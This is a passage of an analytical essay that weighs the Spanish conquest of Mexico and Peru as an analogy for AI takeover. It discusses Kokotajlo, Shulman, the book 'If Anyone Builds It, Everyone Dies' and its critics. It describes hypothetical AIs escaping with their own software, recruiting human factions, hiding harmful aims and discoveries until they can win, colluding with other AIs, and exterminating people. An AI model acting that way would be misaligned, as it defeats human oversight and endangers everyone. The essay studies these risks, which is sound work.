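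Peru is a harder case for Kokotajlo's argument. According to Diamond, smallpox travelled overland ahead of the Spaniards, killed the emperor Huayna Capac around 1526 and then his chosen heir, and so caused the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common anyway. That is a good reason to think the caveat about disease weakens his argument only a little, but the caveat still applies.

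### A test he set himself

In May 2020, early in this reading, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to conclude and how confident he was. He later marked the results.

| Prediction | Confidence | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés had a better than 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Correct |
| Disease deaths among Cortés's allies and enemies were within a factor of ten | 80% | Correct, though his source gave no figures |
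| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Correct |
| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts with Europeans | 90% | Hard to settle, probably true |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Some text would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between unclear and wrong |
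| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Correct: Pizarro had interviewed him |

He had also expected handheld guns to matter little, and he still thought so afterwards, though cannon were useful for knocking down fortifications. He had ranked steel armour as the Spaniards' most important technology but later put horses first. He had left ships off the list, but came to think that the brigantines on the lake might have been necessary for victory. He was also surprised by Aztec intelligence-gathering, which he judged extremely good from the moment Cortés arrived.

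This test is better than nothing, as one reader told him, but the criteria were vague and Kokotajlo graded himself. He used William Prescott's long narrative of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, published in the first half of the nineteenth century. This choice affects the result on disease. He gave Cortés a good chance without smallpox partly because he thought Cortés had already ruled Mexico for months before it arrived, a story that Townsend doesn't believe. Kokotajlo also blamed the Aztecs' attempts to take captives in battle, an explanation that Martin rejects.

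The prediction about Aztec cunning matters most to his theory, because he had added cunning to the usual explanation, technology. After reading Prescott, he could not say whether the Aztecs had lacked cunning. The Incas fit the theory better. They knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, walked unarmed into Pizarro's ambush, and kept obeying their emperor after the Spaniards captured him.

### Whether the Spaniards conquered anything

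The blogger behind Metaphor Hacker objected to Prescott as a source and then to the idea of a conquest. *So you think you have a historical analogy?*, the blog's 2019 reading list, recommends several historians who think Europeans were much weaker in this period than most people believe. One of them, Jason Sharman, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no significant military superiority over their non-Western opponents and relied on local allies. John Thornton writes in a 2012 history of the Atlantic world that slow-firing guns cannot let a few people defeat many unless something else helps them.

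In the exchange, the blogger denied that such small groups had conquered so much. On this view, calling Cortés a conqueror means accepting his propaganda. He and Pizarro brought down two recent and unpopular empires with local help, and Spanish control of most people came much later. The blogger also wanted to count the failures. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and the Portuguese gained little in Japan and less in China.

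Kokotajlo replied that by this standard Alexander did not conquer Persia either. He argued that the important date for AI is when the losing side loses its last realistic chance to throw the newcomers out. If that happens early, it hardly helps the losers that the newcomers need another century to control everyone. This seems right, since a Mexican town could run its own affairs for generations after 1521 and still have no way to expel Spain, but his argument also needs evidence of when the chance was lost, which he didn't give. He also still counted good weapons among the causes, along with ships, navigation and experience, and Sharman's argument is evidence against including weapons. But if the Europeans had no real advantage in weapons, the conquests are more surprising, which strengthens Kokotajlo's main point, provided they still count as conquests.

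### Allies who do the conquering

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, used the comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He credited it to "an OpenAI employee", almost certainly Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time. Shulman stressed that most of the people who overthrew the Aztecs were locals with grievances, and that Spain gradually subjugated them as well. He thinks human factions could do much of an AI's work in the same way, each trying to get the best deal for itself. An AI that had escaped with its own software might offer a country behind in the technology race a chance to catch up, in return for factories and data centres. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, hoped no government would be so stupid, but Shulman answered that one might accept for fear that another would.

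Shulman also said that an AI might need fewer allies than Cortés did if it could make their weapons much more accurate. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten an army with far better technology. Shulman replied that the American army could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but legal and ethical limits made it hard to suppress an insurgency. He thought an AI willing to watch everyone through billions of phones would not have that difficulty. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

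Shulman said he focused on methods that require little new technology because public discussion had neglected them, and he contrasted them with the microscopic machines that Yudkowsky talks about. The two uses of the conquest differ in the same way, since Yudkowsky's warrior loses to a weapon that nobody on the beach could have imagined, while Kokotajlo's conquistadors win with ordinary advantages and many local allies. Evidence that the Tlaxcalans decided the war in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to invent something unimaginable. An AI might also be able to design such a weapon and still be bad at winning people over.

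## Whether the story supports a conclusion about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares do not lay their argument out as premises. The story and the pages that follow it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* come down to roughly this:

1. The strangers can build a ship that we could not build, so they probably have other things that we could not build and have not seen.
2. We can't say how they would beat us, but we probably couldn't say it even if they had a way, so our failure is hardly evidence that we are safe.
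3. The less we understand some part of the world, the more a cleverer opponent can surprise us there.
4. We should therefore expect to lose.

A reader can take the story to support the modest claim that nobody should insist on hearing the exact method before taking a threat seriously, or the strong claim that humanity would almost certainly lose to a superintelligence.

The story supports the modest claim well, but simple arithmetic shows why it can't support the strong one. Suppose warriors would fail to name a real secret weapon 99 times in 100, and would always fail when there was none. A warrior who gave the strangers a 5 per cent chance of having such a weapon should still give them just under 5 per cent after failing to think of one. A warrior who started at 95 per cent should stay at about 95. The argument removes a bad reason for confidence but barely changes the chance of defeat.

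Only the ship can raise that chance. The guesser in the book infers better bows from better boats, but Yudkowsky and Soares grant that fearing defeat would mean extrapolating "quite a lot from the boat's size." They rely on other examples to argue that poorly understood areas can hold surprises. Designers can now make optical illusions that nobody could have made fifty years ago, because researchers have learned how the brain processes colour and motion. An AI that understood memory equally well might make people remember orders that their boss never gave. Yudkowsky and Soares say only "maybe, maybe not" to this, and they allow that physics may contain no great superweapon that an AI could build with followers and hired workers.

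Whether we should expect defeat also depends on how large the AI's advantage is, how fast it can turn that advantage into weapons, and what people can do beforehand. Most critics of the book challenge it on these points, and few mention the Aztecs. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes the Aztec comparison approvingly.

### A weapon nobody can name

It is hard to see what could count against the claim that an AI would win by "methods you didn't know were possible". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses a version of this objection from a sceptic named Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. The paper argues that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a fair answer,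 but it doesn't show that a threat from AI is probable.

Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Kokotajlo about disease in the Americas, makes a broader complaint with two colleagues at Mechanize, an AI company. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. They compare the book's suspicion of friendly AI to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. They criticize the book's account of what an AI would want and don't discuss the Aztec story, but their complaint applies at least as well to weapons that no one can name as to hidden motives.

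One part of the claim can be tested before superintelligence exists. If greater ability leads to methods that experts have overlooked, AI systems should start finding such methods as they improve, and in 2026 they did. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a quantum-resistant digital signature scheme being considered as an American standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model found it in 60 hours, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years.

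In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. Computer scientists had used that assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. A computer had checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

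Both results surprised experts, who could still understand them afterwards. They are more like a loss at chess than like the stick on the beach, because the rules of mathematics are fully known. They are good evidence that AI can find what specialists miss under known rules, but little evidence about attacks that exploit undiscovered laws of nature. Being able to understand an attack afterwards is limited comfort, though. Anthropic published its attack, and nobody was using HAWK yet, but an AI that meant harm would have kept the discovery to itself until it was too late for its victims to understand it.

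### Ships that came and lost

Yudkowsky and Soares picked a case in which the newcomers won. The blogger behind Metaphor Hacker made a similar complaint about Kokotajlo's conquests and wanted to count the failures. The choice of case matters more for Yudkowsky and Soares because they write that shocking new technology is what "has usually happened" when groups with different levels of technology meet. That is a claim about frequency, and at that point in their book they support it with the Aztecs and an imaginary cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

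The Maya who fought Hernández de Córdoba in 1517 had also seen large ships arrive. They would have been right to infer from the ships that the strangers had unknown weapons, since the Spaniards had muskets, but wrong to infer from the weapons that they would lose that day.

A defender of the story has two answers. The first is that the friend on the beach assumes a rule, that an enemy who cannot be shown to have a winning method does not have one, and a single counterexample refutes that rule, however the example was chosen. This answer works for the modest claim. The second is that the gap between a superintelligence and humanity would be far wider than the gap between Spain and the Maya, so failures across small gaps are irrelevant. That may be true, but then the conclusion depends on the width of the gap, which the story gives no information about.

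Choosing another comparison doesn't solve the problem. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but prefers to compare it to a parent. A five-year-old planning to sneak ice cream can't tell which clues will give the plan away, such as superglue on the floor and on the child's hands. This improves on the Aztec story in one respect, because the parent wins by knowing more and planning better, without any secret weapon, but everybody still knows in advance who wins.

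Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, shows how easily such comparisons can support either side. The book's online supplement lists reasons why superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while AI's predecessors have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. He is discussing how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and he cites the 1825 cavalry instead of the Aztecs, but his warning about mistaken parallels applies to both.

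### Clever minds and old inventions

The Spaniards had inherited steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, which many generations of people across Eurasia had developed by trial and error. They were not cleverer than the Mexica. So the story shows that people with better technology can defeat people who lack it, but the book's argument depends on a claim about better thinking. A new superintelligence would start with roughly the technology humans have, and would have to invent better weapons before it could use them.

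Kraus objects to the book's wider claim that intelligence is not the same as power, and that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard even for a mind well above the human level. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book defines intelligence as both predicting and steering the world, which makes every intelligent system an actor by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them. That is a reasonable point about the definition, but the review also says that language models only predict and cannot act. This no longer describes the AI agents that companies sell, in which a trained model plans a task and carries it out.

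Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question about invention mainly by pointing to speed. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one would do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks. They ask whether human civilisation would have learned to design living things from scratch by the year 3000, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week. They argue that experiments need not slow it down much, because reactions inside a cell are fast and biology is slow because of the people doing it.

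Their main historical evidence is protein folding. In 2006 Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which a superintelligence designs its own version of biology. To do this, it had to predict how certain proteins fold. When the scenario appeared in print in 2008, critics called that step fantasy. Some cited a proof that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving every case is likely to exist. Yudkowsky replied that physics isn't known to solve such problems efficiently either, so real proteins must sometimes fold into shapes that aren't the lowest-energy ones. He also argued that a slightly mutated protein must usually fold much like the original, or evolution could not work, and that a mind could learn this regularity.

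He predicted that a superintelligence could work out the shapes of a few carefully chosen proteins, and he was right by a wide margin. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can do little else, now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins. This success for his way of reasoning should make people slower to call a scientific problem impossible for AI. It is weaker evidence that thinking can replace experiments, because AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades.

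The supplement's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from the store and one hour inside. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast. At the book's speeds, if just one per cent of a thousand years' work is waiting that no one can shorten, the work takes a little over ten years instead of five weeks.

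Much therefore depends on whether a clever mind can shorten the wait, and the supplement suggests several ways. The mind could get more from old data, run many cheap and unreliable tests at once, build faster laboratories, or design a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. Engineers took the last approach when they gave GPS satellites two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without. The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after researchers improved their methods. That example shows that delays can shrink, but saving two years out of fifteen is far less than reducing centuries to days.

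The book also argues that an AI's surprises are likely to come in biology, because scientists understand it poorly. But an AI would start with the data those scientists have collected, and the less they have measured, the more it would have to measure for itself.

Recent protein design gives a sense of what AI can do now. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. It took laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

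If each design has the same independent chance of working, a batch of twenty still has about a 90 per cent chance of containing one that works, so the supplement's advice to run many tests at once is sound for a single part. A machine that needs ten new parts to all work the first time would succeed about once in four billion attempts. A superintelligence would presumably do much better than GPT-6.2, but nobody knows how much better anyone can do without further lab tests.

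Results like those on HAWK and 3-SAT need no laboratory, so this delay doesn't apply to them. If an AI develops an unexpected weapon early, the weapon seems more likely to be a way to break into other people's computers than a new form of life.

Reason also objects that economies and ecosystems are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict. This is probably true, but it matters less than it appears to. Cortés could not predict Mexican politics either, and a side in a conflict only has to cope with uncertainty better than its opponents do.

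### The people who build the ship

Perhaps the most important disanalogy with the beach story is that AI developers build their models and can repeatedly test and change them before deploying them. The Mexica did not build the Spanish ships, and they had no way to test Cortés or change him before he landed. Kraus, Barnett's group and Clara Collier all rely on this difference, but they are answering the book's general case rather than the beach story.

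Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies become safe when people use early versions, find the faults and correct them. They expect that many AIs will fall between one that can do nothing and one that can conquer the world, that these will sometimes resist control, and that people will learn from them what needs fixing. They compare these AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Kraus adds that cheap AI models could read a more powerful one's messages and memory for signs of a plot, and that laboratories could better guard their models and biological materials.

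Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every such test happens before the AI is able to win, but the safeguards have to work after that point, on the first try. In the supplement, they compare relying on these tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars based on tests done on Earth.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks this reply depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. If AI improves step by step, each model will be similar enough to the last for earlier lessons to help. Yudkowsky told her that his argument does not depend on a leap. He has a point, since even slow progress eventually produces a first AI that could win, and an AI with hidden aims would have reason to behave well until then. But without a leap, it is much harder to be certain that all the earlier work will fail, as the strong claim requires.

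Kraus also doubts that people would be as careless as they are in the book's scenario. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training, yet the company behind it does no real safety testing. Sable later starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. But the scenario was never a forecast, so its flaws don't show that real developers would be more careful.

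Two things weaken the disanalogy. Engineers build an AI by training it, which produces billions of numbers from which nobody can read its plans, so building it doesn't tell them what it will do. They may also neglect the precautions they know about. The Argument's reviewer imagines security experts devising a perfect prison for a superintelligence, but doubts that anyone would stick to it, because people already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

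Kraus also hopes that other AIs will help, since there could be billions of capable ones by the time a superintelligence appears. Mexico is a discouraging precedent, since many of the powerful third parties there joined the newcomers. The supplement similarly predicts that the AIs would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that AIs may be easier to align than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent a general conspiracy. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of AIs without knowing whose side they would take.

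### Defeat without extinction

The Aztec empire fell, but the Nahua people survived, and more than a million people speak Nahuatl today. The conquest therefore cannot support the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superior AI would kill everyone.

Transformer's reviewer liked the Aztec comparison as an account of how humanity might lose, but he writes that the book does not satisfactorily explain why an AI with strange goals would exterminate people, when humans have kept monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of people wanting timber and farmland. This weakens the monkey example, although those endangered species have not gone extinct.

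The book gives its answer in the chapter before the Aztec story, without relying on the conquest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would be a nuisance to a superintelligence because they have nuclear weapons and could build a rival to it. They also argue that its factories would keep multiplying until the planet could not shed their heat, and that it might run them hot enough to boil the oceans. Some hope that an AI would spare humanity because doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking someone who has fifty billion dollars for a hundred million, a request they expect to fail even though it is for only 0.2 per cent of the fortune.

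The letter fails because the rich person has no reason to care about a stranger, so the example assumes that the AI would not care about people at all. Collier questions that assumption, pointing out that today's AIs learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour so far has had quite understandable motives. The events on the Mexican coast are not evidence about whether an AI would care about people.

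The conquest suggests one reason the defeated survived. The Spaniards wanted tribute, food and labour, and they could get none of these from an empty country. An AI that took control while people still ran the power stations and chip factories would likewise need those people. Once machines could do that work, the AI would no longer need them, and they would lose the protection that the Nahuas had in 1521.
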